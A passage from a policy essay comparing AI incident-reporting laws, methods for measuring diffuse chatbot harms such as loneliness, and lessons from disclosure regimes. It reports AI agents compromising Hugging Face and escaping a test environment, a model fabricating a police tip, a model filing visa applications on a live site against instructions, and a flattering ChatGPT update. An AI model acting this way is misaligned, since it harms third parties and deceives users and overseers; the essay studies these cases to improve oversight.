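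Secrecy protects details that could help attackers and may make developers more candid, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the reports. GovAI notes that the AI Act does not require developers to share lessons routinely. In aviation, the compromise is to publish reports with the names removed, but this would be harder in AI because the industry is so small.

### How the regimes compare

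| Regime | What triggers a report | Near misses | Who reports | Deadline | To whom | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Only as background | Developers of the most powerful general models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (hiring from December 2027) | The same harms from a high-risk system | No | Developers; deployers must alert them | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | Authorities |
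| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights, catastrophe, dangerous deception | Only deception | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | Officials; annual summary |
| New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | Essentially as in California | Only deception | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | State authorities | Officials; annual report in New York from 2028 |
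| US federal guidance | An agent's significant uninstructed actions that break its limits | Yes | Organisations that train or test agents, voluntarily | None in law | NIST, NSA, CISA and affected parties | The public, if the developer shares it |
| US aviation, ASRS | Any mistake or hazard | Yes | Anyone, voluntarily | 10 days to qualify for the waiver | NASA | Selected reports, without names |
| US medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | Yes, for manufacturers | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Usually 30 days; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA and manufacturers | Most reports are public |
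| US chemicals, section 8(e) | Information that supports a conclusion of substantial risk | No event needed | Makers, importers, processors, distributors | 30 days | EPA | Many notices, some with details removed |

The state AI laws require faster reports than the older regimes do, but they cover fewer kinds of incidents. A manufacturer has 30 days to report an infusion pump that falls silent, even if no one was hurt, while an AI developer may not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

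### Four events

| Event | State laws | EU AI Act | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents compromise Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Disputed | Yes |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | No | No | Probably |
| A hiring tool is biased | No | From December 2027, if someone finds the bias | No |
| A chatbot makes millions slightly lonelier | No | No | No |

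Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face incident, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Only the part of California's definition about deceiving the developer might fit, and officials said the incident did not meet the threshold. New York and Illinois would probably reach the same result.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Fischer and Presta think its definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover this one, because the agents caused none of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it but that future incidents may escape the requirement. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Huxiu also questions whether the Act applies, because its definition of a general-purpose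 model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test.

This uncertainty has already affected reporting. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about a later incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

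The false police tip landed in a spam folder and injured nobody, so neither the states nor the EU would require a report. That might have changed if detectives had arrested someone because of it. Under the federal guidance, whether the tip is reportable depends on what limits Anthropic had set. The company had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden filling in forms. Still, inventing evidence in a murder case surely breaks an implicit policy. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after a practice version failed to load. That case is easier to decide because Anthropic had told the model to use the practice version.

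State laws on catastrophic risk do not cover the hiring tool, and the federal guidance does not apply because the software stayed within its limits. Article 73 of the EU AI Act can cover it, since EU law prohibits discrimination in employment and the Act counts breaches of such protections as serious incidents. But an employer that hires 40 people a year could hardly detect a slight bias. The developer has to report only if somebody finds a link between the software and the discrimination, so the duty will work well only if the tool is monitored well.

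The harm to lonely users escapes the reporting rules for several separate reasons, so fixing one would not be enough. The state laws and the EU's definition both depend on how badly a person, a piece of property or an institution has been harmed, and no user has been seriously harmed. The laws also require a specific incident, and there was none. A general-purpose chatbot is not a high-risk system just because people talk to it when they are lonely, so Article 73 does not apply. Finally, the reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so without an incident they never start.

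The total could still be large. Suppose 10% of people are lonely enough to worry a doctor, loneliness follows a bell curve, and a chatbot raises every user's loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations. The share of people who are that lonely then rises to about 11.9%, which is 1.9 million more people among 100 million users. California's threshold for a catastrophe is 50 serious injuries from a single incident, so these people would not count toward it even if they were seriously ill.

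### Proposed amendments

GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, along with incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It would require independent investigations of cases that are serious enough, and specify which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they did and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI also suggests trying safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly.

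It also proposes more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the agent. The Philadelphia police could not have reported the false tip as an AI incident, because it looked like a message from a member of the public. If agents had to identify themselves and the company running them, victims could report incidents without waiting for the developer to call, which took 81 days in the Philadelphia case.

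These changes would clearly bring the Hugging Face incident under state law, and probably the false tip too. They would do little about the hiring tool, because that case involves no agent and no escape.

Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, would change which developers the rules cover. They object that New York identifies dangerous AI by the resources used to train it, and would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They also want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open model, which anyone can download, may never see what people do with it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and no developer's logs would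 record its activity.

A law that applied to AI based on where people use it could cover hiring tools and health chatbots. Whether it also covered loneliness would depend on what it required those developers to report.

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI argue that the computing power used to train a model can serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the filter spares small companies. That is a good argument for rules about catastrophes, which probably depend on how capable a model is. It is much weaker for harm from everyday use, because a companion app with 50 million users could run on a model smaller than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is itself one of Anthropic's smaller models. The number of users is a better filter for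 diffuse harm, and a developer knows that number at least as well as it knows the computing power.

### Cost, floods and secrets

The first report takes little time. California's form would take an engineer about an hour, while the EPA expects a company to spend 50 hours on a notice about a chemical. Developers that operate in several places face duplicate reports, but SB 53 already addresses this by letting California accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict. Gailmard and colleagues add that a reporting system does not necessarily need a new agency or a large budget. Independent investigations are expensive, which is a good reason to reserve them for serious cases.

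Suppose AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and one task in a million produces a near miss. Developers would then file 36,500 reports a year, less than a third of what NASA expects to receive from aviation. At NASA's cost of about $24 per report, processing them would cost under $1 million a year. If an expert had to reconstruct each near miss from the logs for $2,000, the total would be $73 million a year. A regulator could therefore afford to read every report but should investigate only a small share.

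Large numbers of reports are more dangerous when they hide something, as the unpublished stapler reports did at the FDA. Developers could report serious incidents at once and summarise repeated near misses every quarter, on the terms suggested earlier for device-style summaries. Matias and Zhang think reporting would improve if the state built infrastructure that made it cheaper. They also note that AI has no standards for incident reports, so a regulator cannot add up reports from different companies.

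Security is a better reason for caution, because an honest account of how an agent got out of its test environment may help someone else get an agent out, particularly if other developers have the same weakness. But this only justifies limiting who reads a report and when. A developer can put the technical details in a confidential annex, and the regulator can warn other developers privately and publish the rest of the report once they have fixed the fault. SB 53 already requires the office that receives reports to restrict access to developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

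These objections to reporting are weak in the case of loneliness among users. A study of users' moods would not help anyone carry out an attack, and a developer would file only a few such reports a year.

### A duty that could reach diffuse harm

To catch the lonely users, a law has to drop the requirement of an event. Chemicals law does this by asking for evidence, and European device law by asking about rates. An AI rule could borrow from both:

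1. A developer with more than 10 million users must report, within 30 days, any study, survey or analysis of logs that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product worsens an outcome on an official list, such as loneliness.
2. The duty applies if the developer's best estimate is that the product has pushed more than 10,000 people past a level of harm that the regulator has set.
3. The developer must also report if a measure that the regulator has told it to track becomes significantly worse than forecast, even if nobody knows why.

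The second clause requires developers to report even a small effect if it reaches enough users. On the same assumptions, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations among 10 million users would push about 187,000 people past the level, far above the limit. An effect a twentieth of that size would push about 8,800 people past it, too few to require a report.

The estimate would be rough, and a developer might dispute that its product caused the harm. It should still have to report, as chemical companies must. The regulator should set the forecast in the third clause, because developers who set their own could avoid reporting by making pessimistic forecasts, as European device manufacturers can.

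## Measuring harm that no single person can report

A developer can report a rise in loneliness or unfair rejections only if somebody has measured it. Complaints and news stories are the easiest evidence to collect, and the best-known public records of AI harm rely on the press. But these sources are a poor guide to diffuse harm, because they cover only harm that someone has noticed.

### What incident databases count

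The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit a news article through a web form, and editors decide whether to add it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI-related headlines from around the world, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

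Both sources count news events rather than people harmed. Richards and colleagues note that nearly all the articles in the AI Incident Database are in English and that a handful of people have submitted hundreds each. One of these contributors stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when time ran out. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire by sound, perhaps because a small team of editors submitted many of the articles. If the database grows faster next year, the cause could be more harm, more press interest or one volunteer submitting more articles.

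Social media has a similar bias. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that this fault affected almost everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve spiritual delusions and ChatGPT. Some had lasted for weeks, but OpenAI had published no comparable response by the time their paper appeared in June. The problem was probably harder to fix, and the researchers suspect that individual stories were also weaker evidence of a pattern.

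### How developers responded to recorded harms

Richards and colleagues found five official company statements in the database. One was about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and another was about a security robot that hit a toddler in a shopping centre. In both cases, the company could hardly have denied what happened.

Incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when it was obvious which company was responsible. Those in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up about 9% of the database but 29% of those with a response. In these cases, parents, schools, police and legislators responded because there was no company to do so.

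The victim's identity may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft answered the Tay incident with a blog post, but in another case, where it harmed an organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month. This evidence is weak because only 48 incidents had any tagged response, but it suggests that companies respond to victims who can put pressure on them, and diffuse harm has no such victims.

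Sean McGregor, who founded the database, hoped that companies and governments would add their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) reports that after eight years this has not happened as hoped, largely because of worries about liability. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, since they already know how to share such data and would meet less political resistance. That may be realistic, but a government that collected only security incidents would not learn about biased hiring tools or lonely users.

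### How many people a study needs

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users would suffer some bad outcome anyway, such as serious loneliness, and the chatbot raises the share to 11%. That is one extra person in every hundred, and nobody could tell which one. Across 1.2 billion users, roughly the number ChatGPT has each week, that would be 12 million extra people.

To detect the rise, researchers could compare users of the chatbot with similar people who do not use it. The number of people they need in each group is

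n = 7.849 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The constant 7.849 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With shares of 10% and 11%, n is 7.849 × 0.1879 / 0.0001, or about 14,700 people per group. A rise half as large, to 10.5%, would take about 58,000. With 312 people per group, about the size of the trial by Zhao and colleagues, researchers could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to nearly 18%. That trial could pick up smaller effects because it measured loneliness on a scale, several times, instead of asking a yes-or-no question.

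A large sample doesn't help if the groups differed from the start. If lonely people chat more, comparing 10 million heavy users with 10 million light ones will measure the difference between the groups precisely without showing how much of it chatting caused.

| Method | Data needed | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reports | Reports, and the make-up of the whole user population | No |
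| Usage logs | Conversations, or labels that describe them | Not alone |
| Repeated surveys | The same people's answers over time | Rarely |
| Randomised product change | Who got which version, and what happened to them | Yes |
| Staggered product change | Outcomes in each place before and after | Yes, if the places would otherwise have changed alike |
| Outside audit | The system's answers or the developer's records | Only if the records include an experiment |

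### Pooling individual reports

One rejected job applicant can rarely tell whether the rejection was unfair, but many applicants' reports together may reveal a pattern. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for whether a group appears too often among the people who report. It works like this:

1. The organiser lists the groups to check, such as women over 55, and finds out what share of all applicants each one makes up.
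2. The organiser decides how many times larger a group's share of the reports may be than its share of applicants. Call this limit β.
3. People report bad outcomes and state their age, sex or other relevant characteristics.
4. After each report, the organiser updates a score for every group, and raises an alarm if a score passes a threshold.

One version of the score works like a gambler's winnings. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and β is 1.5, so the organiser tolerates the group filing up to 15% of the reports. The gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that each report will come from the group. At the highest stake allowed, the money grows by 85% when the gambler is right and shrinks by 15% when the gambler is wrong. If the group files exactly 15% of the reports, these bets break even on average. With 29 groups to check and at most a 10% chance of any false alarm, the organiser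 raises the alarm at 290 dollars. If the group files 30% of the reports, reaching that amount would take about 80 reports. The organiser can check the total after every report without exceeding the 10% limit.

An alarm shows that the group reports more harm, which does not prove that it suffers more. To infer that it does, the organiser has to assume a limit on how much more readily the group reports a given harm. If β is 1.75 and the group reports at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The organiser cannot confirm the 1.25 from the reports alone, but could check a sample of them.

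Dai and colleagues tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Researchers established only in later studies that young men faced the greatest risk. But the test requires someone to know which harm to look for, and in this case doctors' case studies had already pointed to myocarditis.

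The researchers also simulated complaints about mortgages, using real 2019 applications to three large American lenders, to find groups whose financially healthy members were refused unusually often. With β at 1.2, the betting version needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, depending on who complained. The first group it flagged had a true risk about 1.65 to 1.7 times the average. With β at 1.8, it needed thousands of reports, and in one trial it raised no alarm within 40,000. They therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it.

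Unlike the proportional reporting ratio, this test requires data on everyone who used the product. For a hiring tool, employers and the developer have that data. An alarm would justify examining the hiring records but wouldn't prove bias, since a group might also complain more if fewer of its members were qualified or if a campaign encouraged them to complain. Like the ratio, the test misses harms that are spread evenly or that nobody notices, so it is much better at detecting biased hiring than loneliness.

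Someone also has to analyse the reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company and requires a reply, but does not analyse the complaints as a group. Dai and colleagues note in their paper on aggregated reporting that academics who did so found worrying trends.

### Analysing usage logs

Developers can look for signs of harm that users would never report. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and MIT researchers had a language model check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. The model first looked for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. If it found one, it looked for specific signs, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The system stored only the labels and linked them to internal user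 identifiers, so the researchers could follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. The heaviest users also showed more signs of dependence, but this is a correlation, and dependence might cause heavy use. The study covered only English conversations, and its method misses anything the labels do not describe. Anthropic's system Clio partly avoids the labelling problem by grouping similar conversations first and naming the groups afterwards, which can reveal uses nobody thought to look for.

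The most widely quoted figures from usage logs come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025, the company estimated that in a given week:

- 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

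Platformer calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time was 560,000 people. The other two figures come to 1.2 million each, though some users belong to more than one category.

Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 0.07% of users are in crisis, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It will flag 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and about six in ten of those flags will be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in method could change its figures significantly and that future measurements might not be comparable.

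Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because among 800 million people, many would be in crisis even if chatbots did not exist. OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80% across several kinds of mental health conversation. That estimate measures what the model wrote against the company's own standards. It does not measure whether users were any better off.

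### Surveying the same people repeatedly

Surveys can measure things that never appear in a log, such as how often someone sees friends. If researchers survey the same people several times, they can see whether a change in chatbot use comes before or after a change in loneliness.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, surveying them four times according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who increased their use of social chatbots tended to become lonelier later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found evidence only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. A developer free to choose between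 these measures could report either result. The order of events also doesn't prove cause, since a divorce might lead someone to use a chatbot more in March and feel isolated in June.

People also drop out of studies, and they misjudge their own behaviour. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, 442 of the 625 participants answered a follow-up survey. Those who had given up AI for two weeks said they were still using it much less than the comparison group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Surveys are therefore more reliable when researchers can check them against logs.

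### Changing the product for some users

The most reliable way to find out whether a feature does harm is to give it to some users at random and compare them with the rest. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including how lonely they were beforehand. Software companies routinely test new designs this way, but usually to see whether people click or stay longer. To measure harm, a developer would have to ask both groups about their lives.

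Detecting the rise from 10% to 11% would require 29,400 answers in total. If only one in twenty people replied, the developer would have to invite 588,000, less than 0.05% of its 1.2 billion users. A low response rate would be more worrying than the survey's cost, because people whom the feature had made lonelier might be less likely to reply.

If a developer cannot randomise which users get a feature, it can release the feature in some places before others and compare them. Suppose the share of lonely users rises from 10% to 11.2% where the feature is available and from 10% to 10.2% where it is not. The second rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the feature is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 percentage point. This estimate can be wrong if loneliness was already changing at different speeds in different places, or if the developer launched first where it expected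 the best results. A regulator could reduce both risks by choosing the launch order by lot.

Random assignment can isolate only the effects of what researchers assign. In the four-week study by Fang and colleagues, participants were randomly assigned to speak or type to ChatGPT, but they chose how long to chat, so the link between long use and loneliness is a correlation. The advantage of voice at equal levels of use is also less certain than it looks. People in the voice groups chatted for about 6 minutes a day, against just over 4 for those who typed, so matching them by time may compare different kinds of people.

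Zhao and colleagues assigned whether people used AI at all, so their result is better evidence of cause. Two weeks after the experiment, loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the two-week group. The effect was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, but unrelated to how much time they usually spent on it each day. The researchers think extra time with other people explains part of the benefit. That explanation is less certain than the effect, since participants chose how much to socialise. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how they described their feelings.

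### An eight-week test of covert persuasion

A company could instruct its chatbot to push users gently towards a political view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters in three American states. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a phone app, and paid people to use it for four weeks so they would get used to it.

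The study then randomly assigned participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
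|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this rarity does not fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

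Because the assignment was random, the difference between the groups is good evidence of cause. The researchers also found a larger effect, about 0.1 standard deviations, among people who had an opening for such a conversation in the day before the final survey. They warn against reading this larger effect as causal, since it depends on what people chose to talk about.

The experiment was too small to measure a 1-point change well, such as a rise from 10% to 11%. The confidence interval runs from a small change in the wrong direction to a change of nearly 4 points in the intended direction. To detect a 1-point change reliably with the same design, the researchers would have needed about 37,000 people at the end, but they had 2,566. Their combined score from three questions was more precise and showed a small effect.

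The result is reassuring, but only about this method. The researchers changed just the chatbot's instructions, on one subject, and kept it restrained, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Even so, users rated the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

### Outside audits

Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can persuade people covertly only through what it writes, so outsiders can look for signs of persuasion in its answers. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers start to favour one side. This test needs no help from the developer, but it may miss answers that depend on a user's history, and it doesn't measure how the answers change people.

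Volunteers can also donate their data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked YouTube users to install a browser extension and report videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos, and people who did not speak English were worst affected. But people who install such an extension are not typical users. YouTube never said publicly whether it had changed anything as a result.

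To study typical users, auditors need the company's records. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to request such records from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask a national regulator for non-public data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and study a "systemic risk", which can include harm to elections or mental well-being. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data, although it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

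This route covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, researchers can get only records that already exist. If a developer has never asked its users about loneliness, it has no answers to hand over, and collecting them would require something like the duties to investigate discussed earlier.

### Who should hold the data

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, show that no single company always has the records needed to measure such harm. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and sees how people use it. When another company builds an app on a model, that company knows its users, but the model's host sees only the traffic. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, nobody holds the records centrally.

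The strongest objection to collecting more data is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and a label such as "possibly suicidal" is sensitive even if no human has read the conversation. Phang and colleagues kept labels instead of text, which reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the labels stayed linked to users. Asking for consent is fairer, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

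Researchers can measure a harm to millions of people by studying a small sample of users instead of monitoring everyone. A study of 29,400 people involves about one in 41,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Researchers can ask those people for consent, pay them and delete the link to their accounts afterwards. Watching for rare crises is harder to defend because it requires checking almost everyone's conversations.

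A national statistics office could hold the combined data. Stein and colleagues note that Britain's statistics office can legally require businesses to answer its surveys and receives aggregated data from payment companies. The developer could keep the conversations and send only labels under a code number. The office would collect the survey answers, match them to the labels and release totals. It would have no product to defend, but it would need enough technical staff to notice if the labels were wrong, and rules to stop other government departments from using the data to investigate individuals.

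### When only the developer can measure

Outsiders can learn a surprising amount without a developer's help. Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants on people's computers, but that method cannot show whether last month's update to ChatGPT made its users lonelier. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, so their method cannot show how any company's real chatbot affects political opinions. Only the developer can test for such effects by giving two versions of its product to comparable users.

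When a developer measures harm itself, it decides which harms to measure and how to define them. OpenAI wrote the definitions behind its estimates of users in crisis, and outsiders could not rerun the count with different ones. The company consulted more than 170 clinicians, but experts who rated the model's answers in these conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A reasonable change of definition could therefore change the results considerably.

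A regulator can make the decisions that affect the result and leave the technical work to the developer. It would choose the outcome, the survey questions and the smallest effect worth detecting, and randomly assign users to one of two versions. The developer would deliver the two versions, and an independent survey organisation would contact the users. Paying 29,400 people 20 dollars each would cost 588,000 dollars. If the feature is new, the comparison group would receive it a few weeks later than everyone else. If everyone already has the feature, the developer would have to take it away from some users, who may object. A few weeks without it may also be too short to undo a harm that built up over years.

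## Publishing what is found

Once somebody has measured a harm, the easiest thing a government can do is make the developer publish the result, because officials don't have to decide how much harm is acceptable or order anyone to change a product. They count on readers to react and on the developer to care about that reaction. American governments have tried this with factory pollution, restaurant kitchens, tap water and heart surgery, and the effects have varied widely.

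### The action cycle

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 disclosure policies, such as nutrition labels and school report cards, and concluded that they often fail or do harm. (This is the economist David Weil, not Gabriel Weil, who argues for stronger AI liability.) The book uses the term "action cycle" for the process by which disclosure is supposed to work. For a restaurant that has to display a hygiene grade, the cycle has five steps.

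1. The restaurant puts the grade in its window.
2. Diners notice the grade and understand it while they are choosing where to eat.
3. Some of them go elsewhere because of it.
4. The owner notices the lost custom and connects it with the grade.
5. The owner cleans the kitchen.

The first step requires accurate information in a form that lets people compare one restaurant with another. The second requires that the information reach them before they decide. For example, when a test during a house sale finds a high level of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, people usually fix the problem, but owners who test after moving in seldom do. The third step requires readers who care and have an alternative, and the fourth requires a firm that can tell why its customers left. The fifth requires that fixing the problem cost the firm less than losing those customers, and that it be more attractive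 than merely making the figures look better.

Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, argue that disclosure works only if the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both readers and firms. For example, a diner sees the hygiene grade in a restaurant's window without looking for it, and an owner who checks sales every week sees the grade's effect on them.

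If an early step in the cycle is weak, the later steps may have no effect. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in profit from a chatbot and publishes a worrying figure about it on its website. If 2% of customers read the figure and 10% of those leave, the developer loses about $1 million a year and will not spend $3 million a year on a remedy. If the figure appeared on the page where people choose a subscription, half of customers might read it. If 10% of those left, the developer would lose about $25 million a year, which is more than the remedy costs.

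### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known success story. American factories that handle large quantities of listed chemicals must report every year how much they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law does not require any factory to release less, but reported releases fell by 44% in the early years, and by 58% between 1988 and 2005. In 2002 the EPA estimated that a report cost $1,100 on average.

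Investors seem to have paid attention. *The Law and Economics of Environmental Information as Regulation* (Case, 2001) reviews the main studies. James Hamilton examined the share prices of 436 companies on 19 June 1989, the day the EPA first released the data. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in value, beyond what market movements could explain. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen then took the 40 companies with the largest falls and found that they later cut their reported releases by more than others in their industries, including companies that had released more per dollar of sales. Investors probably already knew about the notorious polluters, so how unexpected a figure was seems to have mattered more than how large it was.

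But Madhu Khanna and colleagues studied chemical companies from 1989 to 1994 and found that the companies released less at their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, so the total hardly changed. The researchers thought the public had probably still gained, because much of that waste went to recycling or energy recovery. Brett (2024), in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, counts the same study as evidence of failure. Brett adds that some companies reduced their totals on paper by redefining a process or changing how they estimated releases. In early checks, true releases were up to 2.5 times the reported figure. Don Grant and Andrew Jones (2004) used data on individual plants and concluded that right-to-know programmes had "probably never had any net impact" on manufacturers' environmental performance.

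The 44% fall is a poor measure of what disclosure achieved, because the inventory covered the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group, and other pollution rules became stricter in the same period. The share price studies are better evidence that investors reacted, though the price falls were brief.

Companies also learned from compiling the report, whether or not anyone else read it. They had previously reported pollution under separate permits that used different measures, and nobody had added up the numbers. When Monsanto's managers saw the total, the company promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%.

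Outsiders found the figures harder to use because they give the weight of each chemical but not how poisonous it is. A factory that replaces ten tonnes of a mild irritant with one tonne of a strong carcinogen therefore appears to have improved. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, ran a website called Scorecard that ranked polluters in plain language. It has since closed the site, and most other groups have given up similar projects.

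### Restaurant grades and water notices

Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows in January 1998, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens. Inspectors already gave each restaurant a score out of 100, but few diners ever saw it. Under the new system, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that scores rose and that restaurants' revenue began to depend on their grades. Inspectors could simply have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

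This became a standard example of disclosure that worked, until Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades appeared. As it faded, hospital admissions also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The improvement in health may have had nothing to do with the grades, although diners and owners did respond to them.

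The evidence on tap water is stronger. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger ones had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. Having to mail the reports cut the larger suppliers' violations of water standards by 30% to 44%.

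Customers can hardly have caused this by leaving, because they cannot choose another water company. When the EPA reviewed the reports in 2011, it found that the public thought them "confusing, misleading, and alarming". Brett suggests that managers feared an outcry, or noticed problems sooner because they had to compile the data. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe later found that some suppliers avoided violations of a bacteria standard by taking extra samples. The standard limited the percentage of samples that could test positive, so extra clean samples could keep a supplier under the limit.

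### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country, using the hospital records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They found that operations had shifted towards healthier people, costs had risen, and sicker heart patients had done worse.

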